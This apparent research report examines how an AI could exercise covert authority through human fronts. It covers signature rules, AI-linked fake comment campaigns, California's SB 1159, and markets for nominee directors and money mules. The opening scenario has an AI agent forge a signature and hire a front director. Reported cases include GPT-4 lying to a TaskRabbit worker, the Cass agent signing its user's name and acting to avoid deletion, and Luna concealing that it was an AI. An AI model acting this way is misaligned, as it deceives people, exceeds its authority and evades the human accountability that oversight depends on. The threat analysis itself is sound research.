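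Suppose the agent decides to set up a separate Delaware LLC for its American clients. The founder's firm can be the only member. Someone has to sign the filing, the registered agent needs a human contact, and the tax form must name a responsible party. The founder can fill all three roles by answering a few emails he barely reads, and because he owns the parent firm, naming him on the tax form would be truthful. If he doesn't reply, the agent could enter his name and tax number from the firm's records. That would put a false signature on a declaration made under penalty of perjury, but the founder wouldn't have signed it and an AI can't be prosecuted.

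A British company would be harder because it needs a human director, who since November 2025 has had to verify their identity. The agent therefore could not use the invented consultant or a borrowed name. It could advertise for a part-time director and tell the freelancer who applies that the owner is a busy man abroad. If she knows her role is to keep his name off the documents, she is a front. She owes the laboratory's fees herself if she signs its contract in her own name. If she signs as director, the company owes them, and her main risk is liability for neglecting her duties.

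She may not need to sign many contracts. Once the company exists, the agent can order tests in its name by email, as it did for the founder's firm. The law requires her involvement in the company's registration, its annual filings and the occasional deed, which might take her an afternoon a year.

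## Which filings and official acts need a human name?

An AI that runs a company may need a human signature only a few times a year, but American federal courts require one on every paper that a party files. The signer also promises more than a company director does, by vouching for what the paper says. Since 2023, court papers have included nonexistent cases made up by AI tools, which provide an unusually good way to see whether signers keep that promise.

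### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer in the case, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign each pleading and motion in their own name. According to Richmond (2025), *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, the signer certifies that the filing doesn't serve an improper purpose such as harassment, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to get it. The signer needn't be certain of any of this, but must make a reasonable inquiry before signing.

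Lawyers can't pass this duty to a colleague. In 1989 the Supreme Court said that by signing, a lawyer tells the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment". A lawyer can sign electronically by authorizing a filing made through their court account with their name in the signature block. An AI agent with the lawyer's password could file a paper without that authorization, and the clerk would see no difference.

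A judge who finds a violation may fine the lawyer, make them pay the other side's legal fees or even dismiss the case, but should do no more than is needed to deter a repeat. Courts usually ask whether the lawyer behaved reasonably, so sincerity is not a defense. (Some courts require bad faith if the judge raised the matter without a request from the other side.)

A company can't represent itself in federal court. When an officer of Rawson Plumbing signed its answer to a lawsuit in Wisconsin, the judge treated the paper as unsigned and gave the company 20 days to file a new one through a lawyer. An AI that runs a company would therefore need a human lawyer to sue anyone there, and that lawyer would have a career to lose. An AI that helps an individual faces a lower barrier, because it can write all the papers for a man who represents himself and signs them.

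Some lawyers have lent their names anyway. Out-of-town lawyers often have to work with a local one, and in a 2023 North Carolina case the local lawyer let a baseless motion for fees go ahead without looking into it. He couldn't explain why he had thought it acceptable to be a "rubber stamp", and the judge fined him $2,500. In an Arizona election lawsuit, the retired Harvard professor Alan Dershowitz let other lawyers add his electronic signature to papers as "of counsel", which he thought meant a limited role. The lead lawyer said Dershowitz had approved drafts with emails such as "Excellent work." The trial judge held that a signature counts regardless of the title beside it. An appeals court agreed in 2025 but lifted the sanction on Dershowitz because no court there had announced the rule before.

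### Invented cases as a test of reading

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and got at least six court decisions that did not exist. He wasn't admitted to practice in that court, so a colleague signed the brief. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, the two men stood by the citations and filed what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that in June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that the colleague who signed the brief had read none of the cases it cited.

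Before chatbots, a brief that its signer hadn't read usually looked like any other brief. But anyone who looks up a made-up case finds nothing, so if a filed brief cites one, the signer almost certainly didn't check the citation. AI errors have thus created a sort of natural experiment on whether signers check what they file, which would be hard to test deliberately.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects the court decisions that deal with such material. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represent themselves. In October, the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 885 American entries involving such people and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Pfefferkorn,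 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem persisted despite judges' orders on AI use, ethics opinions and training courses.

Courts had little trouble deciding whom to blame, because a human had signed. The database doesn't name the AI tool in 466 of the 587 lawyers' cases, and the judges didn't need to know which one was used. Among the 158 lawyers' cases with a sum of money attached, the median was $3,000 and the largest was more than $110,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported in October that a federal judge in New York had ended one case over false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000.

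The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes fake police testimony, so the invented material isn't always case law. Judges are sometimes lenient with the person whose role is closest to that of a front. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it.

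It is hard to say how common unread filings are, because Charlotin's database includes only papers with invented material that somebody noticed. It misses unread briefs with accurate citations. Charlotin doesn't think 2,334 cases is many, given how much people file, and a defender of Rule 11 could say that most lawyers do read what they sign, but the count doesn't show that they do.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin credits this largely to better AI. If he is right, signers may be reading no more carefully than before, with less evidence of their carelessness. A capable AI that wanted a lawyer to sign its work unread would not leave this evidence either, because it would not make up cases.

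Some courts have responded by asking for an additional certification. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule, apparently Florida's, that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a similar certificate for AI use but decided against it. A lawyer who signs filings without reading them can do the same with a certificate, though it may remind an honest lawyer to check.

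### Patent applications

The US patent office addressed the same problem in its April 2024 guidance on AI tools. Under its rules, the human who signs a paper must personally enter the signature, so a patent lawyer can't have an AI do it. An AI can't hold an account in the filing system either. Anyone who submits a paper certifies, in much the same words as Rule 11, that they have made a reasonable inquiry, and the office says that trusting an AI tool to be accurate doesn't count as one. The office does not generally ask applicants to disclose that an AI drafted the paper.

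A patent application must also name an inventor, and a 2022 appeals court decision, *Thaler v. Vidal*, settled that only a natural person can be one. Each inventor signs a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor of the claimed invention, and a knowingly false declaration can bring up to five years in prison. In November 2025 the patent office issued new guidance on inventions made with AI. The guidance treats AI as a tool and bases inventorship on whether a human conceived the invention, but it did not change the signature rules.

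If an AI conceived the whole invention, nobody can truthfully sign the inventor's declaration. But the patent office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones, and an examiner has no routine way to check. A false declaration would probably come to light only if the patent became valuable enough for a competitor to challenge it in court and question the supposed inventor under oath.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

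Well before chatbots, American banks showed that people will sign documents in bulk without reading them. In many states a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's house. Lenders used to prove the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claimed personal knowledge of the loan and signed in front of a notary. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month. That left about a minute for each. He said he didn't read every paragraph and the notary wasn't there when he signed.

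At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage papers for lenders, temporary workers signed as an employee named Linda Green because her name was short and easy to spell. The press called the practice *robo-signing*, although the signers were human. One told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he earned $10 an hour and signed about 4,000 documents a day. DocX's founder admitted in 2012 that the company had produced more than a million documents with false signatures, and went to prison for five years. The same year, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses.

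These companies wanted to process foreclosures quickly, not to hide who made the decisions, and in practice a rule that required a person to read the documents came to require only a signature. Notaries are supposed to be independent witnesses, but they did no better, because they worked in the same offices on the same stacks of paper. Stephan's practices came out because a volunteer lawyer in Maine, defending a woman facing foreclosure, questioned him under oath. Most borrowers never had a lawyer who could do that.

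### Bills, pardons and the autopen

Under Article I of the US Constitution, if the President approves a bill, "he shall sign it". A bill he neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is still in session. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the President may tell a subordinate to affix his signature, for example with an *autopen*, a machine that reproduces a signature in ink, but can't delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama was the first to sign a bill this way, in May 2011, when he was in France and parts of the Patriot Act were about to expire.

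Under the opinion, the President must make the decision himself, but a machine can apply his signature, so the signature no longer proves that he made the decision. The dispute over President Biden's autopen is about whether he made the decisions behind the signatures.

Donald Trump and House Republicans say aides used the autopen for pardons and orders that Joe Biden had not decided on himself. Biden says he made every decision. Trump ordered an investigation in June 2025. In October the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority reported that it considered actions void if they lacked documented approval from Biden, and in November Trump declared that everything Biden had signed by autopen was terminated.

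That declaration matters little for executive orders, since any President can revoke a predecessor's. Pardons are different because the Constitution doesn't say how a President must grant one and doesn't provide for a successor to revoke it. A federal appeals court said in 2024 that a pardon needn't even be in writing. No court appears to have set aside a Biden pardon because of the autopen, and the 2005 opinion still seems to be the department's view.

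Both sides have argued about the evidence for a conversation. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the approval to use the autopen for Biden's last pardons came in a late-night email from his chief of staff's account. If an AI had got into that account and sent the email, the pardons would have looked the same on paper but been invalid in principle, because the President would not have decided anything.

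Less senior officials have a similar duty, but courts largely decline to check whether they fulfil it. In a dispute over the fees that livestock agents in Kansas City could charge, the Supreme Court held in 1936 that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary of Agriculture had to consider the evidence himself, though his staff could sift it for him. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should never have been allowed to question him about how he had done this. Judges still generally refuse to allow such questioning unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

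### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister to handle public procurement and keep it free of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. The Albanian constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to be ministers, which excludes software, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

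The announcement went further than the president's decree appointing the government, which made Rama legally responsible for creating the virtual minister and for how it works. The decree did not make Diella a minister in the ordinary sense. The arrangement is nearly the reverse of covert AI authority because Diella is openly an AI, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it decides and how much its human operators decide.

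### The air-quality comments

Members of the public can usually comment on a proposed regulation without signing anything; an email with a name at the bottom is enough. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, learned that such a name proves little about who is behind a comment.

The district had spent nearly two years on two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid a fee for each gas appliance and faced rising targets for electric sales. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most of its agenda items draw fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

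The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he did not say who had paid. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people from a database of advocates.

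Staff became suspicious because one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several came from the same CiviClick address under different names. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff then wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them.

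Three out of five is a large share of a very small sample. If the five were a random sample, the true share of letters sent without the person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. They probably weren't random, because people whose names had been misused might have been more likely than others to answer, or less likely if they deleted the agency's email as spam. The agency said it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

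It is also unclear whether AI wrote the letters. CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers it to clients for personalizing messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency had not definitively concluded that the comments were AI-generated. Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026. Twenty-two state and local officials later asked California's attorney general for one, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. The Sierra Club, which supported the rules, also says that at least ten people's names appeared on emails without their consent in a similar Bay Area campaign.

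Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the emails don't fully explain it. The local US attorney had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people attended the meeting in person or online to argue both sides.

As far as anyone knows, humans planned the whole campaign, so it isn't a case of covert AI authority, but it shows that a public body could receive 20,000 letters before an important vote and be unable to find out afterwards who sent them. Older technology can cause the same problem. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet regulation were fake. One college student submitted more than 7 million of them.

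### SB 1159, clause by clause

The air-quality case helped produce a new California law, SB 1159. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), the final votes were 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the bill's full text. The longest part excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the meaning of "person" or "member of the public" in seven laws, including those on public records, open meetings, state regulations and environmental review. An agency can therefore treat a records request from a bot as one that no person made.

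This stops a bot only if the agency recognizes it as one. It also doesn't change how companies are treated. The Legislature says that the terms still cover "legally recognized entities capable of genuine participation in democratic governance". An agency might argue that a company run by an AI isn't capable of that, but the phrase appears in the bill's statement of intent, and the definitions just list corporations and other entities as persons.

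A second clause lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to check whether AI is present. The bill borrows its criteria from California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI companies to offer free detection tools. Under the act as passed in 2024, the tools cover images, video and audio made by the company's own system. They don't cover text, so they would not have helped with 20,000 emails.

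The third clause lets a natural person use AI, including assistive technology for a disability, to deal with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A woman may ask a chatbot to turn her complaint about a landfill into a proper letter, but it is less clear how many letters would be too many. The group Oakland Privacy opposed the bill, and the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes its fear that officials will answer unwelcome speech with "you’re not human, you’re an AI". The group argued that agencies already had ways to deal with fraudulent bulk emails and floods of requests.

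New section 8319 of the Government Code is the most important clause for covert AI authority. It forbids a person to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before an agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. This goes further than the state's 2018 bot law, which covers only sales and elections. Unlike the changed definitions, section 8319 isn't tied to particular laws.

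Each condition limits it, however:

- *A person* must do it *knowingly*, which leaves the same gap as in the bot law when an AI acts without its owner's knowledge.
- The person must *use artificial intelligence*. If CiviClick's denial is true, any false letters in the air-quality case would fall outside the ban, because ordinary bulk-mailing software isn't AI.
- The claim must be *false*. If a real woman agrees to send a letter that an AI wrote, then a natural person did submit it.

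The bill includes no penalty for breaking section 8319 and no rule for what happens to a decision that false comments influenced. The committee's analysis of the March draft doesn't mention the ban, which suggests legislators added it later. They also dropped the Political Reform Act, which governs lobbying and campaign money, from the list of laws with new definitions. The new definitions therefore don't cover an AI that lobbies a legislator, although section 8319 might still apply if the legislator's office counts as a governmental agency.

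### The consultancy's comment and the official's signature

In step (c) of the example, the consultancy's AI agent files applications with a public agency and tries to influence a proposed rule on food labels. Each application needs the signature its form requires, often that of a company officer who swears that the contents are true. The agent can send the applications to the freelancer it hired as a director, and she can sign them the way Stephan signed his affidavits. If the agency refuses a permit and the firm wants to sue in federal court, it also needs a lawyer, who might ask to speak to the owner.

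The comment on the rule needs no signature, so the agent has several ways to send it to a California agency.

| Whose name is on the comment | Position under SB 1159 |
|---|---|
| The consultancy's | Probably allowed, since a company is a person; the law doesn't say whether a human there must have approved the comment |
| The invented consultant's | A false claim that a human took part, but a violation only if some person knew |
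| A real cheese maker's, without asking him | The same, and possibly identity theft |
| A dozen clients', each of whom agreed to send it | Allowed, if each sends an ordinary number of comments |

The last way is the safest for the agent and probably the most persuasive. When staff call to check, the clients will say that they sent the letters and meant them. They may well be right that the rule would help them. But the agency won't learn that one AI chose the argument, wrote all twelve versions and stands to gain the business.

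Suppose that the official who adopts the rule in step (d) works for a federal agency and pastes the agent's draft into the final text without reading it. Something similar has happened in the courts. In October 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, told the Senate that they had withdrawn error-filled orders their staff had prepared with AI tools, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. The lawyers in those cases had noticed the mistakes, as opposing lawyers do with invented citations in briefs. Readers would have less to notice in a well-written labelling rule.

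If someone challenged the rule, the court would examine whether the right official had adopted it and whether the published reasons supported it. Vaping companies once objected that a career employee had signed a Food and Drug Administration rule that only a properly appointed officer could issue. An appeals court rejected the objection in 2020 because the agency's commissioner had since ratified the rule, and it accepted his statement that he had considered the rule independently. The food-labelling official or her superior could save the agent's rule the same way, with a new signature.

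## How easily are human fronts found, and how are they exposed?

A director or official who signs papers unread already holds a post, but an AI working from outside would first have to find someone to take one. There are very few recorded cases of an AI hiring a person to hide behind, so the best evidence on the supply and price of fronts comes from the fraudsters, tax evaders, spies and North Korean programmers who needed them.

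### Companies sold without questions

An AI that only wants a company may not need a human front, because *corporate service providers* set up companies for clients. Under international standards against money laundering, authorities should be able to find out who really owns each company, but in practice this works only if the provider checks who the client is. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers do this by sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries in 2010 and 2011. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and a good deal of privacy, and asked what documents they would have to supply.

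In 48% of the replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and in 22% the provider asked for no identity documents at all. Many providers never answered, but most of those also ignored a later, harmless enquiry, so they were probably not being cautious. Even if silence counts as a refusal, 8.4% of the emails in the international sample produced an offer of an untraceable company. If each email has the same independent chance, 27 emails would give a 90% chance of at least one offer. Writing that many would be a tedious day's work for a person, but an AI agent could easily write friendly emails from an invented consultant.

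Untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. A customer would have had to approach about 8 providers in developed countries to get one, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. American company-formation firms were laxer than those in any other country except Kenya, and providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the worst.

Findley and colleagues also varied the emails to test what made providers more careful. A customer from a country known for corruption who worked in government procurement had no more trouble than one from Denmark or New Zealand. A customer with apparent links to terrorist financing had to approach 18 or 19 providers to be offered an untraceable company, instead of 11 or 12. Reminding providers of international penalties made no clear difference, but in the United States, mentioning the tax authority cut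 the share who offered an untraceable company from 11.1% to 7.6%.

When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of providers asking for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. Findley and colleagues conclude that many providers can be bribed, but their other figures make this less clear. The share offering a company with no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that difference could be chance, and more providers didn't reply. Requests for documents may have fallen as much because the offer put off careful firms as because it tempted careless ones.

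They stopped at the offer and never bought a company, so some providers might have asked for papers later. The results are also old, though a repeat in 2020 and 2021 found little change. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that 10% of the new emails produced an offer with no identity check, against 8.7% in the first round. Several governments had meanwhile created public registers of companies' real owners. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the small rise may mean nothing, but the rules did not visibly help. (Some countries have tightened their registers since.)

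Even an untraceable company needs somebody to open its bank account or meet its landlord. One American provider refused a customer with apparent terrorist links. He wrote that a working Florida company would need someone local to put their name on it, and that he wouldn't consider lending his own for less than $5,000 a month.

### Directors for hire

A *nominee director* lends their name to a company while someone else makes the decisions, which is legal in many countries. ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies*, an investigation by international journalists based on leaked files, found fees as low as $90. A group of 28 nominees had represented more than 21,000 companies, and some individuals had represented as many as 4,000 each. One Panama firm promised clients that its directors would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation".

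The roughly 600 residents of the Channel island of Sark at one point held 15,000 directorships between them. The British government ended the practice in the late 1990s, but many of the nominees moved to places such as Cyprus, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates and resumed work, so the crackdown did little to reduce the supply of fronts.

Some people may not know that they are named as nominees. Two Latvian names were on the papers of hundreds of companies, including two companies behind the owner of a ship that pirates seized in 2008 with 33 tanks on board. A journalist traced one of the men, an insurance broker in Riga, who denied knowing anything about the companies. A woman who said she knew the other described him as a half-blind man living on the streets.

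Human fronts in Britain have been recruited through Facebook. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes a post that offered £450 a time, up to four times, without explaining publicly what the work was. Dozens of people responded. The woman who posted it had been an officer of up to 23 companies, and one respondent became a director of several within weeks. Such directors usually resigned after a few months, and a resident of the Philippines took over.

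The companies existed to claim a tax incentive fraudulently. The tax authority had tried to stop this by limiting the incentive to companies with directors in Britain, so the organizers hired British directors and replaced them with cheaper ones once the claims were under way. Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, believes the recruits knew nothing about the tax fraud. But they confirmed on the register that they controlled companies they did not control, which makes them fronts in the sense used here.

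The think tank also forecast in February 2025 that Britain's new identity checks on directors would increase the demand for such people. Before the checks, it was usually cheaper for fraudsters to invent a director, but a real person has genuine documents to show. The food-labelling consultancy's AI agent would face the same incentive, because its invented consultant can't pass the check either. The forecast explains how the effect would work but gives no figures for its size.

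A front who is likely to take the blame can cost much more. According to Credit Connect's *Four-year ban for director at companies linked to fraudulent scheme*, one man received more than £250,000 to become the sole director of 12 British companies in financial distress in 2022 and 2023. That is over £20,000 a company, about 46 times the Facebook price. When the companies went into liquidation, investigators found that he had not tried hard enough to trace assets worth more than £8 million, and he was banned from acting as a director for nine years.

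Under *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, guidance from the British tax authority HMRC, a registered director is legally responsible even if they are only a figurehead. This matters less to a director who lives abroad. Tax Policy Associates (2025) argues that foreign directors will probably ignore fines and that prosecuting them is impossible in practice.

### Bank accounts for hire

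A *money mule* receives stolen money in their bank account and sends it on. An AI that can hold cryptocurrency has less need for mules, but many landlords and suppliers still want a bank transfer.

Some money mules don't fully understand what they are doing. *Analysis of Increasing Malwares and Cyber Crimes Using Economic Approach* (2014) describes criminals who attract mules with fake job offers and promises of high commissions, and it counts the mules among the victims. An AI that hired a freelancer for real work would need less of a cover story than these criminals do. *Tide* (2026), a program that generates artificial bank data for testing detection software, models recruits mainly as people aged 18 to 24 who are short of money and people over 65 who are vulnerable to exploitation.

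*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) gives some idea of how long money mules last. It uses five years of records from 96,091 Indian bank accounts, of which 2,683 belonged to mules. The accounts are not a random sample, so these figures don't show how common mules are. The median mule account had 1,196 transactions before the cutoff the researchers applied to its history, though some of these were probably ordinary spending from before the owner became a mule. One example account moved money in and out unusually fast in most of the last 24 weeks, so an account can apparently behave suspiciously for months before anyone acts.

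### An American face for North Korean workers

The closest precedent for a rule that creates demand for fronts comes from remote work. North Korea earns foreign currency by placing programmers in jobs at foreign companies under false names. American employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, and they usually send the employee a laptop. The programmers used stolen identities for the check, but they had no American address for the laptop, so they needed a real American to provide one.

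In 2020 a stranger contacted Christina Chapman, an Arizona resident, through LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of their company, Michigan Public (2025) reported. She took in employers' laptops and logged on to them so that North Korean workers appeared to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, this went on from October 2020 to October 2023. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* reports that 309 companies, including a television network and a car maker, hired workers with her help. The workers used the identities of 68 Americans, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million.

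In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison. IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) lists what she had to give up: $284,555.92 meant for the workers and a further $176,850. According to Fortune (2025), the second sum is what she had charged the workers. It comes to about $59,000 a year, or 1% of the scheme's revenue. Divided among the 309 employers, it is about $570 each, close to the price in the British Facebook post, though Chapman did much more work and received a much longer sentence.

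Her lawyers said that at first she did not understand how serious or illegal the work was. She also said she didn't know that a country under sanctions was involved, though prosecutors argued that the harm to victims was significant regardless. She knew she was helping people hide where they were, which made her a front even if she didn't know whom she was working for.

It is unclear what first drew the FBI's attention to her. When agents searched her home in 2023, they found more than 90 devices, many with notes giving the company and identity each belonged to.

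Employers' checks did not stop the workers at those 309 companies, but they made the scheme more expensive, since the workers needed stolen documents and had to pay Chapman. Stricter checks seem to have worked better, because the workers also tried to get jobs at two federal agencies and failed. Employers' checks also led the workers to rely on someone within reach of American law. The workers were overseas and have mostly stayed out of reach, but Chapman had the evidence in a house in the US. An official quoted by WYSU (2025) said North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens".

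There have been plenty of human fronts. Fortune (2025) reported that the authorities announced raids on 29 other laptop farms in June 2025. Two more Americans have since received prison sentences, one of 108 months, for a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million, according to the Justice Department. These cases don't show whether Chapman's sentence has made new recruits harder to find.

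### AIs that hire people

AI agents can already find people to do errands. Pereira's *RentAHuman.ai* (2026) describes a website where people list their location, skills and price, and AI agents can hire them to collect documents, attend meetings or sign forms. In late 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, with listed locations in over 100 countries, and said it held payment until the client approved proof that the job was done.

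That number is a poor measure of supply, because profiles are free to create and the site's front page doesn't show how many jobs have been completed. Even a completed job may not have come from an AI, since humans can post jobs too. People who sign up know that a machine may be hiring them, so RentAHuman is better evidence that people will openly take instructions from an AI than that they would help one hide. Someone who signs a delivery form for an AI becomes a front only if they let others think the business is their own.

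A longer experiment began in San Francisco on April 1, 2026, when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real settings, opened a shop called Andon Market. The manager is Luna, an AI agent running on a Claude model. The founders gave it $100,000 and a credit card and told it to make a profit. Moneywise reports that one founder told USA Today, "We did have to sign the lease", and that the company still approves significant purchases. The lease is for three years, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

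Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. Fortune (2026) says that it hired two full-time workers, whose legal employer is Andon Labs, while Pirate Wires mentions three workers, one of them part-time. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, the agent credits the lab with giving it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences" and complains of suppliers who stopped replying.

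Applicants may have applied and sat through interviews without knowing that their interviewer, Luna, was an AI. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna never began by saying it was an AI and admitted it only when pressed, for example when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera. It treated suppliers the same way. Nothing suggests that the lab wanted to fool applicants, and the shop's press release said openly that an AI was in charge. Once hired, they worked for a known company that guaranteed their pay, which is much more reassurance than a front would get.

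One employee told Pirate Wires that working for Luna was the easiest job he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it had forgotten its own attendance policy and had to look it up. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), Luna recommended dismissal only after a member of the lab's staff prompted it and told it that he had asked the worker to think about whether the job was "really the right fit". An AI with a memory this poor would struggle to keep several fronts' stories consistent for years. However, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models.

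The mathematician Hannah Fry ran a less supervised experiment with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They built an agent called Cass, gave it email, social media accounts and a bank card, and left it about two weeks to show what it could do. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes how Cass, when told to report a pothole in London, complained to the council and then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. Fry became a proxy for a letter she hadn't asked for, much like the people whose names appeared on the air-quality comments in California.

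Cass does not seem to have tried hiring anyone, even when it failed a website's anti-bot checks while trying to buy paperclips. Told that it would be switched off unless its online mug shop made a sale by 9 a.m., it wrote to a newspaper's technology editor to promote the shop, saying truthfully that it was an AI facing deletion. It sold nothing. Later Fry, posing as a stranger, talked it into handing over its passwords, which it then posted on a public website. An AI this easy to trick would be a risky employer for a front, and a front who fell out with it could probably find out a lot.

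An earlier model, GPT-4, got a stranger's help by lying in a test that OpenAI reported in March 2023. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle of the kind that keeps bots off websites. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and the model said that it was a person with poor eyesight. The worker then solved the puzzle. A researcher had given the model hints and operated the website for it, so the test is better evidence that the model would lie than that it could recruit people on its own.

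### Could an AI talk someone into it?

Most of the human recruiters in these cases showed little skill. A Facebook post and a LinkedIn message were enough to recruit people, and temporary workers signed American foreclosure papers in someone else's name for $10 an hour. If that's typical, an AI that can send messages and pay people could find a front without being unusually persuasive.

An AI may be unusually persuasive anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to make real donations. Canvassers are paid to talk strangers into things, so this comparison is closer to recruitment than experiments in which people rate their opinions before and after reading a message.

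A donation is still a single lawful act that costs a known amount, whereas a front takes on a risk that can last for years and has time to reconsider or tell someone. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI can keep someone acting as a front. But the study suggests that an AI could reach people whom a Facebook post wouldn't tempt, including people with a clean record and some money, who would make better fronts.

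Each approach also carries a small risk for the recruiter. Some of the providers in *Global Shell Games* took the emails for a scam, and a few threatened to report them to the police. An AI could make ten thousand approaches as easily as ten, but many more people might then complain.

### What gave them away

The identity check did not expose the front in any of the human cases, unsurprisingly, since the front was there to pass it. Liquidators came in to the 12 British companies because money was missing. A leak exposed the nominee directors. The Facebook recruits came to light because one woman's name was linked to so many companies, and researchers with good software could follow it from one to the next.

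Chapman's house is a similar case, since it held evidence of hundreds of jobs. Reusing a front saves money but leaves a pattern. An AI that used each person only once would be harder to trace this way, but it would have to recruit more often and trust more people.

The fronts whose lifespans appear below were all caught or noticed. Findley and colleagues point out that the shell-company cases known to the police and press are unrepresentative for the same reason. Fronts who were never found may have lasted longer, and the figures don't show how many such fronts there are. The last two rows are comparisons that involve no fronts.

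| Case | What the person knew | What was paid | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee directors in the leaked files | That they were standing in for an owner; often nothing about the business | From $90 | More than a decade for some from Sark | A leak to journalists |
| Facebook recruits in Britain | That they weren't in control; probably not the tax fraud | £450 a time | Usually a few months per company | Researchers tracing company records |
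| Director of 12 failing British companies | Unclear | Over £250,000 | About two years | Liquidation and an official investigation |
| Indian money mules | Unclear, and probably varied | Unknown | Months in one plotted example | Banks flagged the accounts |
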